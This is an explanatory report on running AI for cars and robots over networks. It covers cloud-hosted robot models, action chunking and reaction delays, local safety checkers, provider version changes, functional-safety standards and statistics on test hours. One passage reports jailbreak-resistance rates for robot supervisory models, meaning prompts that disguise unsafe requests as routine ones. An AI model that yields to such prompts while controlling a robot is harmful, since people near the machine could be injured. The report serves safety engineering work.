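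Another reason is that a car designed now may be on the road into the 2040s, and its maker would need the service to exist everywhere for that long. In *AI-RAN*, Blackman (2026) calls the use of radio networks to host AI "immature, speculative" and warns that operators may again build first and look for applications later, as they did with 5G. BT plans a trial on its live network in Birmingham in 2027, iFeng reports, and Deutsche Telekom plans to move from the laboratory to field trials the same year. These are trials, so a car maker could not base a fallback plan on them.

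Some operators divide the work more cautiously than Huang's phrase suggests. At NVIDIA's Berlin conference in October 2026, according to iFeng, Deutsche Telekom and NVIDIA showed a system in which the robot handles real-time perception and movement, nearby edge computers coordinate several robots and adapt their models, and a central data centre does the large-scale training. If the network failed, such a robot would lose its coordination with the others but could still perceive its surroundings and stop.

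The disagreement is about how much the vehicle must be able to do alone. If it must be able to finish any journey, network AI can only refine its driving, and a car maker has little reason to pay for reserved capacity. If it only has to reach a safe stop, the network could let it drive in places or at speeds that its own computer could not handle. The operators therefore need a safe stop to be enough. But a vehicle that needs the larger model in the network will lose it at handovers, in congestion and in blackouts, and has to be safe with its own smaller model each time.

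For slow machines on a single site, where stopping is safe and the site owner can add masts, the operators' case is already reasonable. For cars on public roads, the on-board view is stronger, because no operator has published how often losses occur in succession or how much its AI service slows when the radio network is busy. The stadium would be a good place to measure both, because a sold-out match loads the radio network and the processors at the same time, and the robots are slow enough to test safely. T-Mobile could record every response time during the match, switch the server off without notice, and publish how long each robot took to stop.

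## Robots whose AI model runs in the cloud

The stadium robots in Los Angeles rely on remote AI mainly to talk to fans. Other robots rely on it to move their arms and hands, using a vision-language-action model (VLA), a learned component that turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the mug on the plate" into movements.

Developers usually start with a model trained on pictures and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. For the model in *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind spent 12 months recording people as they steered two-armed robots. The training on pictures and text helps a VLA with objects and wordings that the recordings don't contain, but it also makes the model large.

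*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives two examples of how long these models take to run. OpenVLA, with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), needs at least 321 milliseconds per answer on a data-centre processor, even in a version optimised for speed. The smaller π0, with 3 billion, takes 46 milliseconds on a powerful desktop graphics card just to process its input, while its robot needs a new movement command every 20 milliseconds. Such hardware is hard to mount on a mobile robot, so developers often put it elsewhere, which adds a network delay.

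### A large model in the cloud and a small one on the robot

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics runs a large learned model in the cloud and a small learned action decoder on the robot's own computer. The developers cut the cloud model's response time from seconds to under 160 milliseconds, partly by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The whole system takes about 250 milliseconds to turn camera images into a batch of movement commands. Because each batch holds several movements, the robot still receives 50 commands a second.

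A high command rate makes a robot's motion smooth, but the robot still acts on old information if the delay is long. During a 250-millisecond delay, a hand moving at half a metre per second travels 12.5 centimetres.

Gemini Robotics succeeded more than 80% of the time on half of 20 test tasks, which included folding cloth and opening a glasses case. Two rival models, trained on the same data, ran on a workstation with a desktop graphics card. On some of the hardest tasks, only Gemini Robotics succeeded at all. These results support using a larger remote model, but the three models also differed in design, so size may not explain the whole gap.

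The decoder turns the cloud model's output into movements and cannot produce any without it. Unlike the Ulm car's on-board planner, it therefore cannot serve as a fallback. If the link fails, the robot can only finish the movements it already has and stop.

### What on-device models give up

In June 2025, Parada's *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices* introduced a version of Gemini Robotics that runs entirely on the robot and needs no data network. For unfamiliar tasks and complicated instructions, she still directed developers to the larger model.

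A second on-device version followed in July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) compares how well the two versions learned to control unfamiliar robots as developers supplied more hours of training data per task.

| Robot | Version | Success with least data | Success with most data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO101 | 1 | 0% | 6.7% |
| SO101 | 2 | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| Dexmate | 1 | 13.3% | 33.3% |
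| Dexmate | 2 | 24.4% | 75.6% |

The improvement in one year is large, but about one attempt in four still failed. Google DeepMind considers the model competitive with larger ones on tasks similar to those it was trained on, but weaker on unfamiliar tasks and on robots with many joints.

The larger models of 2026 are strongest in those areas. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a VLA that controls an entire humanoid, including a hand with 22 separate joint movements. A reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans the task and calls on the VLA to carry out each step.

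*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented the next VLA on 10 November. *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a pilot with Mercedes-Benz in which this model controlled a humanoid's hands and arms while a reasoning model tracked the work. The robot succeeded in 96% of its pick-and-pack operations. It is unclear how much of the new VLA runs on the robot. The 96% figure measures completed work, so it doesn't show how close the robot came to anyone.

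Developers can also split the AI between the cloud and the robot. In *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026), a slow cloud model plans from a delayed image, while a small vision module on the robot processes the current one. A second small module combines the plan with the current view to produce movements. If a cup slides 5 centimetres while the cloud model is computing, the robot can still correct its grasp. But if somebody has just leaned into the space the planned movement passes through, the second module would have to override the plan, and its training may not have prepared it for that.

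### How short action sequences hide the delay

A vision-language-action (VLA) model usually outputs a short sequence of planned movements, called a chunk. In the simplest scheme, the robot executes one chunk, then stops and waits for the next. The pauses slow the work and change how the robot moves, which can make a model trained on continuous motion perform worse.

Alternatively, the model can compute the next chunk of actions while the robot executes the current one. The delay then runs from the camera image until the new chunk is ready, and *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) counts network time as part of it. Switching between chunks is difficult. If the old chunk would take the robot above an obstacle and the new one would take it below, switching halfway makes the robot jerk violently.

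Real-time chunking, a method from Black and colleagues, makes each new chunk of movements continue the old one. Suppose a chunk has 50 movements of 20 milliseconds each, a new computation starts every 25 movements, and the delay is 13 movements, or 260 milliseconds.

1. The computation starts from the current image, and the robot carries on with the old chunk.
2. The robot will have executed 13 more old movements before the new chunk arrives. The method therefore freezes the first 13 movements of the new chunk at those old values.
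3. The next 12 movements also overlap with the old chunk. The method pulls them towards the old plan, strongly at first and then less.
4. The last 25 movements extend beyond the old chunk, so the model chooses them freely.

The strength of the pull in step 3 is:

weight = c × (e^c − 1) ÷ (e − 1), where c = (H − s − i) ÷ (H − s − d + 1)

H is the chunk length, s the number of movements between computations, d the delay measured in movements, and i the position in the chunk, counted from zero. In the example, the weight is 0.82 for the first movement after the frozen ones, 0.16 for the seventh and almost zero for the twelfth. The model builds a chunk by refining random numbers in several steps, and the method applies the pull at each step, so developers can add it to an existing model without retraining.

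Black and colleagues tested the method on 12 fast-moving simulated tasks and 6 real tasks that used two robot arms. It kept working with delays of more than 300 milliseconds, over 30% of the length of a chunk, even when the robot had to light a match. The robot performed the same motion 20% faster than with the stop-and-wait scheme, and more smoothly than with any competing method.

The method works only if the delay is at most half the chunk's length, which is 500 milliseconds in the example. With a longer delay, the robot runs out of movements before the next chunk arrives.

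Variable delays are another weakness because the method predicts the next delay from recent ones. If it predicts 260 milliseconds and the chunk takes 400, the robot executes seven more old movements that the new chunk matches only loosely, and the switch may be jerky. Laboratory tests can hide this problem because delays on a mobile network are far less regular. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) used a constant delay of 267 milliseconds, adding idle time whenever the model finished early. On the same hardware, the natural delay typically varied by no more than the duration of one movement.

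### When a person steps in

Chunking keeps the delay from interrupting the task, but the robot still reacts late to a person who enters its workspace. If someone reaches in just after the camera has taken the image for the next chunk, that chunk does not account for them. The computation for the chunk after that starts 500 milliseconds later, and its result arrives after another 260. The robot may therefore continue as planned for 760 milliseconds.

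The table shows the same case for other delays, with the robot's hand moving at half a metre per second.

| Delay | Earliest reaction | Latest reaction | Distance travelled by then, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 100 ms | 600 ms | 30 cm |
| 260 ms | 260 ms | 760 ms | 38 cm |
| 440 ms | 440 ms | 940 ms | 47 cm |

Moving the model onto the robot would remove only part of the wait, because much of it comes from the 500 milliseconds between computations. With a delay of 260 milliseconds, starting each computation as soon as the last one ends would cut the worst-case wait to 520 milliseconds. But it would need nearly twice as much server time, and Black and colleagues warn that switching chunks more often can make the motion jerkier.

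Real-time chunking can also weaken the robot's reaction. The first chunk that takes account of the person is still tied to the old plan for a further 12 movements, about a quarter of a second, although the old plan's influence fades quickly. A later variant, described in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025), ties the new chunk only to the frozen movements, which should let the robot change course more sharply.

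All these times assume that the model reacts correctly. If nobody stepped into the workspace in its training recordings, the model may continue its task when someone does. By comparison, the scanner and nearby controller in the factory example respond in 130 milliseconds, during which the hand moves 6.5 centimetres, and they need no information about the robot's task.

### The layer that has to stay on the robot

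A chunk is only a list of commands, so a small conventional program on the robot can check each command before it reaches the motors. This program is the local checker from the first section, and it has three main jobs.

The program caps the speed of each joint, whatever the model commands, and stops the arm if it pushes harder than allowed. Halving the speed cuts the energy of an impact to a quarter, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed.

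When a scanner detects somebody too close, a certified controller triggers a protective stop, which halts the robot partway through its current chunk of movements. The robot should then delete the remaining movements. Otherwise it might resume a plan made before the person arrived.

**Rejecting stale commands.** Each chunk of movements should carry the time of the image it was based on, so that the robot can reject old ones. Chunking makes the age limit hard to set. In the example, a limit of 300 milliseconds would reject most of the robot's ordinary movements, which are based on images up to 760 milliseconds old. A limit of 800 milliseconds would let the robot work, but using such old information near people is acceptable only with a separate protective stop. When valid movements run out, the robot must slow down under control instead of repeating its last command.

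Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* for the first version similarly advised developers to connect the vision-language-action (VLA) model to safety-critical controllers that prevent collisions and limit force. The 2026 card also recommends balance control and functional safety mechanisms specific to the robot's hardware. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (Ali, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026), a review of cloud-based control, likewise favours the cloud for long-range planning and learning, and concludes that fast safety-critical loops usually need local or edge control.

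Stopping a robot does not always make it safe. Cutting the power would topple the humanoid described in the first section, and could make a gripper drop a heavy part on somebody's foot. Speed and force limits also don't remove the hazard from what the robot is holding. A hand that moves slowly and presses gently is still dangerous if it holds a lit match near somebody's sleeve.

### Tests of learned safety filters

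A reasoning model can recognise dangers of that kind, so Google DeepMind uses one as a further filter. Parada reports that ER 2 is better than earlier models at detecting people nearby and can safely stop the robot if someone comes too close. A new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when uncertain.

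Stopping for people has been described as a key requirement of the standards for robots that work beside humans. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) prohibits safety-critical uses, including any in which a malfunction could foreseeably injure somebody. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which covers an earlier model, describes the stopping feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The two positions are compatible if the learned stop only supplements a certified one. A factory that removed its laser scanner and relied on ER 2 instead would lack the evidence for its safety case and break the provider's terms.

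EconoTimes reports Google DeepMind's figures for resistance to jailbreaks, which are instructions that disguise an unsafe request as a routine one. ER 2 resisted 82% of attempts, and a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 99.5%. This is a real improvement, but at Argon's rate 1 in 200 attempts would still succeed, and an attacker can make that many. Google DeepMind described Argon as a simulation engine that helped it develop the new VLA, so the higher figure may not apply to the model that supervises a working robot.

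There is less evidence for the physical layer. Google DeepMind tracked collision rates and motion quality for On-Device 2 on particular robots, but the model card gives no figures. The tests mainly covered standing robots with two arms, and the company says they did not cover the risks of mobile robots and whole-body control.

A plant would therefore need its own tests of the limits and the protective stop while the VLA model is running. Testers could push a dummy arm into the workspace at random moments, because the reaction time depends on when the intrusion happens within a chunk of actions. They should also repeat the tests with the model sending the worst commands that the limits allow, because a stop that works only when the model behaves well adds little protection.

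### The model that answers may not be the model tested

A robot maker that rents a model over the network doesn't control when it changes. Ali and colleagues list unsafe model updates and version drift among the risks of cloud control. Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2 and its successor 103 days apart. By contrast, the railway interlocking program at Achau had evolved over 30 years, and Siemens could move it unchanged to a new computer.

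| Change at the provider | What the robot's owner may see | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| A new model under the same name | Different movements, with no error message | A fixed version, which the robot checks |
| Retirement of the model | Requests fail after the shutdown date | Notice that is longer than a full retest |
| A compressed or smaller model at busy times | Worse answers at some hours | A ban in the contract, and test images sent at all hours |
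| The same model answering differently | Movements that vary between runs | Repeated trials instead of single ones |

Compression means storing a model's numbers less precisely so that the model runs faster. A provider might do this when demand is high, and most customers would not notice. But a robot might miss a narrow slot slightly more often, and the fault would be hard to trace because it would disappear overnight, when demand fell.

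Even when nothing in the system has changed, a VLA of the kind that Black and colleagues tested can produce a different movement from the same image, because it starts each chunk of actions from new random numbers. A tester can reuse the same random numbers, but the small calculation differences that complicate voting may remain. One successful run is therefore little evidence that the next will succeed.

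The most basic protection is a fixed version. The provider gives the model an exact identifier and promises not to change anything it refers to, including the number format. This promise matters even more for split designs, because the module on the robot was trained to work with one specific cloud model. If the provider replaced only the cloud half, the local half might misinterpret its output. The robot could guard against this as the VDA's parked cars do, by not moving when the two versions do not match.

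Providers also retire fixed versions. According to Google Cloud's *Generative AI on Vertex AI deprecations*, a service stays available for at least a contractual period after the company announces its retirement. One software module had exactly a year. The policy covers only services listed in the terms. In October 2026, Google announced that it would retire an image-generation model on the same day it released the successor, but gave no shutdown date. A robot maker could not plan a retest without that date.

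The terms for robot models are not yet what a plant would want. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* lists ER 2 as a preview version without priority inference, the option that puts a customer's requests ahead of others. At busy times, requests from a robot that uses ER 2 would have to wait.

A retest needs enough trials to detect a decline. Suppose a model fails in 4% of its operations and its replacement fails in 8%. In 100 trials, the replacement has a 9% chance of failing four times or fewer, which would make it look at least as good as the old model. In 1,000 trials, the difference would be clear, with about 40 failures for the old model and 80 for the replacement. Detecting rare dangerous failures takes far more trials.

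How much of the safety case must be redone after a model change depends on how the maker built the case. If it assumes only that the model may send any command within the limits, a new model changes the robot's productivity but leaves the safety argument intact, provided the tests covered the limits themselves. For example, if the speed limit is 1 metre per second but the old model never exceeded 0.4, the engineers may have measured the stopping distance only at 0.4. A robot that moves at 0.9 under the new model is still within the limit, but it needs about five times the braking distance.

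An on-device model avoids most of these problems. The robot's owner can keep the exact file that passed the tests, refuse updates for years, and run the old version alongside the new one before switching. For a plant that changes its production line once a decade, that control may be worth more than the extra tasks a larger cloud model can do.

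## How far safety standards cover learned components

A factory can keep a rented model out of its safety function and certify only the scanner and the controller. That is not possible when the whole task is to recognise something, as in pedestrian detection. One example can show how all the standards apply. A camera on a mast films a bus stop, and a learned detector on an edge server finds the people in the images and sends their positions to passing cars ten times a second. A car can then slow down for a child behind the bus before its own sensors can detect her.

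When a car depends on AI running on a remote server, road-vehicle standards cover only the car. The server falls under IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related control systems, which applies wherever an industry has no standard of its own. ISO 23374 covers both the car and the server, but only inside parking facilities.

### Requirements, code and tests

IEC 61508 expects developers to specify what a program must do, divide it into modules, write and test the code for each, and check every step against the one before. The code that runs a neural network fits this process well, since it mostly multiplies and adds. But whether a vehicle's network detects a child depends on millions of trained parameters, which no reviewer can trace back to a requirement.

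The committee could in principle add a table of techniques for machine learning, graded by SIL like the existing ones. Adler and Klaes (2022) argue in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that this is hard because the existing tables do not state how effective each technique is, and the numerical SIL targets apply only to random hardware faults. As a result, nobody can show that a new technique, such as a check on the training images, is as effective as a code review at SIL 3. SIL 4, the highest level, also looks out of reach because typical classifiers are wrong between 1 time in 10 and 1 time in 1,000, at least ten times as often as it allows.

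The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which is still in force, barely mentions AI. Its tables mark AI-based fault correction as "not recommended" for SIL 2 and above, though a developer may still use such a technique after justifying it to the assessor. The entry concerns software that corrects faults in a running system, so it does not literally apply to a learned pedestrian detector, and the edition has no method for assuring one.

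The third edition will go further, borrowing a classification from ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. Engineers can develop and review class I software fully under existing safety standards. Class II software needs additional methods, which already exist. Nobody has identified a sufficient set of methods for class III. A small network that looks for people in one fixed scene might reach class II if its maker can convince an assessor. A large general-purpose model probably belongs in class III.

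BSI, the British standards body, invited comments on the 2025 draft of *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. Part 1 applied to class I, and to class II when used with a further document, TS 22440. Class III appeared only in a note, which allowed a SIL for the hardware that runs such software. A supplier could therefore truthfully offer a SIL 3 server for a class III detector, but the rating would not show whether the detector can detect children. Part 3, on software, mentioned classes II and III in a sentence so garbled that it could be read as either including or excluding them.

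The final text may be clearer. Voting closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) lists a clarification on AI among the changes. It also lists new guidance on "data driven systems", which is probably not relevant because the corresponding annex in the 2025 IEC draft dealt with programs that engineers configure with application data, not with trained models.

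Several provisions are relevant to remote computing. The draft of Part 3 counted operating systems and software in communication networks as safety-related when they form part of a safety-related system. At the bus stop, this would include the mobile operator's software, unless the designers use a black channel under IEC 61784-3. An annex explains how to stop programs on one computer from interfering with each other's memory or timing, which matters on a server that also runs the radio network. The new edition adds requirements on common-cause failures and on regression testing, which repeats old tests after a change.

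ISO 26262 (*Road vehicles — Functional safety*), the road-vehicle counterpart, applies to systems installed in series-production vehicles, so it does not cover a roadside server. The car maker must still deal with the radio receiver, the timeout and the brakes. For learned components inside the car, UL Solutions expected the third edition to adapt the software part to machine learning (*What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262*, 2024). HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025) gave the end of 2027 as the edition's likely publication date. That looks optimistic, since the vocabulary part was still a working draft in March 2026.

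### Harm without a fault

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses hazards that arise because the specification was incomplete or the performance inadequate. For example, a detector might miss a man carrying a large mirror even though the server, the link and the code all work. Fault-based standards help little in such a case because nothing has broken. A late answer from a working but congested network would arguably also fall under ISO 21448.

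Under ISO 21448, developers look for the conditions that trigger such errors, decide how much remaining risk is acceptable and set test targets to match. The standard accepts several principles for deciding what is acceptable, such as requiring the new function to be at least as good overall as what it replaces, or requiring its safety benefits to outweigh any new risks. For the bus stop, the target might be a maximum miss rate for children at dusk in rain, with enough test cases to support it.

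The way ISO 26262 assigns its safety levels (ASILs) makes this work easy to skip. If a hazard scores low enough, the function gets no ASIL and is rated QM (quality management), which means that ordinary development practice is enough. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm (2026) argue that engineers wrongly take a QM rating to mean that the part cannot cause harm.

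One example is a car that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on suitable motorways. A learned perception module judges whether the road is suitable. If it wrongly judges a road suitable, the driver lets go where steering is needed. The ISO 26262 analysis rated this unintended activation QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. The ISO 21448 analysis found that the same event could cause severe injuries and was only normally controllable, so the remaining risk needed further assessment. The proposed remedy is to check the car's location with different kinds of sensing.

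The example shows that such harm is possible but not how common it is, because Abbaspour and colleagues assumed for the sake of discussion that the risk exceeded the acceptable limit. The QM rating is also uncertain, because in the ASIL table they reproduce, the same severity and controllability give ASIL A or B if the situation is common enough.

The bus-stop detector could easily be rated QM, since its maker might present it as a convenience for an attentive driver who would brake anyway. But after a few months of reliable warnings, drivers may stop slowing down for buses when no warning arrives. A child the detector misses is then in more danger than without the camera, although no fault has occurred and no ASIL applies.

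### Standards written for AI

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), comes closest to covering a vehicle that relies on remote AI. It requires car makers to consider AI outside the vehicle that can affect its safety, such as object detection by external elements. But its scope excludes the development of that external AI. It refers developers to guidance for their own field, and allows them to use ISO/PAS 8800 as a reference if there is none. A car maker must therefore consider what happens if a remote server fails to detect a child, but the document does not require the server's developer to make such failures rare.

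The document covers the whole life of an AI model inside the car, from training data design to measures in operation. Its table of contents includes periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument, and retraining followed by renewed validation and approval. These steps would suit a remote model, but a car maker can take them only if the provider announces each change. No heading in the first 14 clauses mentions networks, remote hosting or third-party services, although individual paragraphs may cover them.

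ISO is turning ISO PAS 8800 into a series of full standards. In October 2026 it registered the first part, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, which again covers systems installed in vehicles. Work began in June on a companion report, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, listed by DIN, the German standards body.

TS 22440 is meant to supply what IEC 61508 lacks for class II. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside the existing functional safety standards. The BSI description adds that the series includes specific details on machine learning and covers how security threats affect safety. The developer of the bus-stop detector would naturally use this series, but it is unfinished. If the new IEC 61508 appears first, as seems likely, it will refer class II developers to requirements that are not yet final.

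Two further documents cover the whole vehicle. ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on designing and testing automated driving systems at Levels 3 and 4. UL 4600, an American standard, requires developers to write a safety case but lets them choose the techniques. Its clauses on data and networking and on bought-in components make it more relevant than the other documents to a rented remote model. It specifies topics for the safety case but sets no test that the remote detector has to pass.

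| Document | Status in early December 2026 | What it covers at the bus stop |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | 2010 edition in force, third edition past its final vote | Server and conventional software; the detector depending on its class |
| ISO 26262 | 2018 edition in force, third edition a working draft according to ISO | Faults inside the car |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 edition in force, second edition a working draft since July according to ISO | Harm to people without any fault |
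| ISO/PAS 8800 | In force since December 2024, revision under way | The car's use of the server's answers |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | In force since January 2024 | Classification, with no binding requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In preparation; comments on Part 3 closed in April according to ISO/IEC | The learned detector |
| ISO/TS 5083 | 2025 edition in force | The automated car as a whole |
| UL 4600 | 2023 edition in force | The safety case, including networks |

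Loss of the connection is therefore the easier problem, because engineers can already handle it with a black channel. The standards are much weaker when a server answers on time but with a wrong list of people, or when the provider changes the model the server runs.

### A conventional function around the learned one

Most developers avoid the gap by keeping the learned component out of the safety function. TR 5469 supports this with four usage levels. At level A, AI is part of the safety function. At level B, developers use AI only while building the function. At level C, AI is outside the function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by making it act more often. At level D, designers have separated AI from the function well enough that it has no effect on it.

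The bus-stop detector is at level A if the car relies on it to brake, and at level C if a conventional on-board function can keep the car safe without it. At level C, the detector can be of any class, and engineers can concentrate the certification effort on the on-board function, a small program that the existing tables cover.

Suppose the bus hides the child until the car is 12 metres away, and the car's own sensors detect anything in its path, whether child or suitcase. If the car needs 0.4 seconds to respond and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it can stop within 12 metres from 33 kilometres an hour. The conventional function limits the car to that speed beside every stationary bus. The car slows down further if the server reports a child, but it can stop in time without that report.

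In this design the server can only make the car more cautious. Its errors can delay the car or remove an additional protection, but they never reduce the safety margin the car needs. The operator gains safety but no speed, which makes the server harder to sell.

Now suppose the operator lets the car pass at 50 kilometres an hour whenever the server reports that nobody is behind the bus. If the server is wrong, the car hits the child at about 41 kilometres an hour, and no on-board check can prevent this because the bus hid the child. The extra 17 kilometres an hour depend entirely on the learned detector, so the detector is at level A again, however the system diagram is drawn.

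Guarding a learned function with a simpler check also fails when the check itself requires recognition. If a person stands on the kerb beside a parking meter, a simple radar function can detect two upright objects next to the lane. To be safe, it would have to slow the car for both, and for every other post along the road. A check that tells them apart, or predicts whether the person will step out, needs the same kind of learned perception as the function it is supposed to guard. Adler and Klaes describe the same conflict for factory robots, where a simple emergency stop is easy to certify but wastes time, while a robot that steers around people has to interpret the situation.

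The Ulm group's checker can also have this problem if the car uses a neural network for its own detections. The server and the car may then miss the same child, just as two similar models that vote may both make the same mistake.

### How good a safety monitor has to be

*Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, 2026) reports simulations of vehicles whose perception and safeguards are both imperfect. Popov, a researcher at City St George's, University of London, built the models with Intel Labs. In the basic model, a car on a motorway meets hazards, mostly manoeuvres by other vehicles, at a rate taken from drone recordings of German traffic. The car may detect a hazard at once, late or not at all. Even if it detects the hazard correctly, its safety monitors may fail to prevent an accident.

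Overlooked hazards had a moderate effect. When the car missed up to 1 hazard in 2,000, the chance of an accident in 9,100 hours (slightly more than a year of continuous driving) stayed below about 4%. Monitor failures raised that chance far more, to about 80% when 1 in a million correctly detected hazards still ended in an accident.

The second figure follows from the number of hazards. In Popov's model, the car meets one about every 22 seconds, or roughly 1.5 million in 9,100 hours. At one failure per million hazards, one or two accidents are likely in that time. A monitor that has to act this often must be extremely reliable, whereas missed detections affect only a small share of the hazards.

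The ranking of the two dangers is less certain for the bus stop. The motorway model assumes that at most 1 in 20,000 overlooked hazards leads directly to an accident. That may be reasonable for a car changing lanes some distance ahead, but it is much too low for a child who steps out 12 metres in front of the bumper. There, missed detections could matter as much as failed monitors. Popov could not estimate these probabilities from the available data and varied them within a plausible range, so his results are more useful for setting requirements than for predicting accidents.

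### Thirty million hours

If no standard can derive a detector's reliability from how its makers built it, they could try to measure it. At a constant rate of dangerous failures r, the chance of seeing none in T hours is:

chance of no failure = e^(−r × T)

To be 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous failures is below r, testers need about 3 ÷ r hours of operation without one. A system that failed at rate r would have only a 5% chance of running that long without a dangerous failure. For a rate of 1 in 10 million hours, the highest that SIL 3 allows, testers need about 30 million hours. The table shows how long 10,000 cars would take to drive these hours if each used the detector for two hours a day.

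| Target | Hours with no failure | Time for the fleet | Time if one failure occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1, weak end | 300,000 | 15 days | 24 days |
| SIL 2, weak end | 3 million | 5 months | 8 months |
| SIL 3, weak end | 30 million | 4 years | 6.5 years |
| SIL 4, weak end | 300 million | 41 years | 65 years |

For comparison, Popov cites 56.7 million miles of driverless operation by Waymo up to January 2025. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 1.9 million hours, a sixteenth of what SIL 3 would take. The hours must also include the situations being assessed, since a million hours of driving past empty bus stops provide no evidence of how a vehicle behaves around children.

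The evidence is much harder to collect if the model changes, because failure-free hours count only toward the version that was running. Suppose a provider replaces the detector every 103 days, the interval between two of Google DeepMind's recent robot models. The fleet then collects about 2 million hours per version. With no failures, this supports a rate below 1 in 690,000 hours, which is enough only for SIL 1. To reach SIL 3 before the next version arrives, the operator would need about 145,000 cars.

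Replaying old recordings through a new version works better for testing perception than driving, because a detector's answers do not change the recorded images, whereas a new planner would have steered the car somewhere else. With a remote detector, testers can also run the old and new versions side by side on the server, let the cars use the old one, and inspect only the images on which the two disagree. This greatly reduces labelling, but it does not reveal a child that both versions miss.

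### Reusing earlier evidence

Bayesian methods can reuse evidence about an earlier version, if somebody can justify how much of it still applies. That evidence can go into the prior, a distribution that describes how likely each possible failure rate is before the new tests. The prior is then updated with every hour of experience.

Suppose the old detector has a convincing record, and the engineers are 95% sure that its replacement is equally good. They assign the other 5% to the possibility that the update introduced a defect that causes one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. About 165,000 failure-free hours would reduce that probability to 1%, and the fleet of 10,000 cars would collect them in just over a week. For a subtler defect that causes one failure in a million hours, the fleet would need nearly three months. Even when evidence from the old detector is reused, ruling out a small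 deterioration therefore takes much more driving than ruling out a large one. The calculation also depends on the 95% figure, which needs support from evidence such as regression tests and knowledge of what the provider changed.

Popov objects to a simpler kind of reuse, which pools all miles into one accident rate, because risk varies with driving conditions and each car meets a different mix of them. He instead estimates a rate for each condition and weights it by how often the car meets that condition. In one of his examples, a car covers 100 miles without an accident, but 45 of them are in the most dangerous condition, which he had expected to make up a tenth of its driving. The predicted chance of an accident per mile rises from 0.23% to 0.30%, whereas a single pooled rate would have fallen. He uses unrealistically high rates to keep the example small.

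Popov's method also lets cars of the same model share evidence. Each car estimates its own mix of conditions and uses the whole fleet's accident rate for each condition. An operator could do the same with bus stops, using data from 500 existing stops to estimate how often the detector misses children in rain or at dusk, and the timetable of a nearby school to estimate how often those conditions occur at the 501st. The method does not establish how much of this evidence still applies after a software change, so engineers have to judge that themselves.

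Popov's colleagues at City developed a cautious variant, conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the prior that gives the most pessimistic prediction. Popov found that it was slightly more optimistic than his detailed method when there were no accidents, and far too pessimistic to be useful after only two accidents in 500 miles. A cautious prior therefore does not guarantee a cautious result if the model ignores the conditions.

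### Integrity levels or assurance cases

Adler and Klaes conclude that AI needs assurance cases, the broader family that includes safety cases, instead of tables that prescribe techniques by SIL. Their main point is that such tables also contain a safety argument, but an implicit one. An assessor can check that a developer used every listed technique, but the table doesn't record why the committee thought those techniques would make the product safe. This did little harm while safety functions were simple. The committee's old assumptions no longer hold for a learned detector in a busy street, and a completed checklist would not reveal this.

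An assurance case states those assumptions explicitly. Adler and Klaes propose modular cases, which fit together like the assumption-guarantee contracts for the parking garage. Their example is a component that reports whether a worker is in an area. If it uses an infrared camera, its case must assume that the worker's body heat is detectable through clothing, and the site may have to restrict what people wear. The developer of the bus-stop detector could supply a case with similar conditions on lighting, camera angle and the exact model version, which the car maker could include in its own case.

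This argument gives too little weight to the advantages of integrity levels. A buyer can order a SIL 2 controller from three suppliers and compare the offers, and an assessor who finds a required technique missing can reject the product without a debate. An assurance case has no such threshold. Its author wants the product approved and may select favourable evidence, so its quality depends on an assessor with the time and knowledge to look for holes. Tables of required techniques can also be used badly, and HORIBA MIRA complains of "tick box" mentalities after nearly 20 years of experience with ISO 26262.

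There is also little practical experience with assurance cases for learned components. Guidance from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC, 2022) lists objectives that a developer of an autonomous system should meet, such as ensuring that the system tolerates inputs unlike its training data. The club has compared the objectives with other guidance and applied them in several projects, but does not yet regard them as proven through use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers reusable templates, including one for systems that keep changing. Its case study is a government tool for evaluating tenders, which does not pose the risk of physical injury that vehicles and plants do.

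Lee and colleagues also identify the weakness that matters most for remote models. Traditional cases assume that engineers can freeze the configuration they have approved, which they cannot do if a third party updates its model without notice. A certificate for the old version would not show that the model had changed. An assurance case alone does not solve this problem, but it can include a version check, like the one suggested for cloud-controlled robots, so that the car stops relying on the detector when the version changes.

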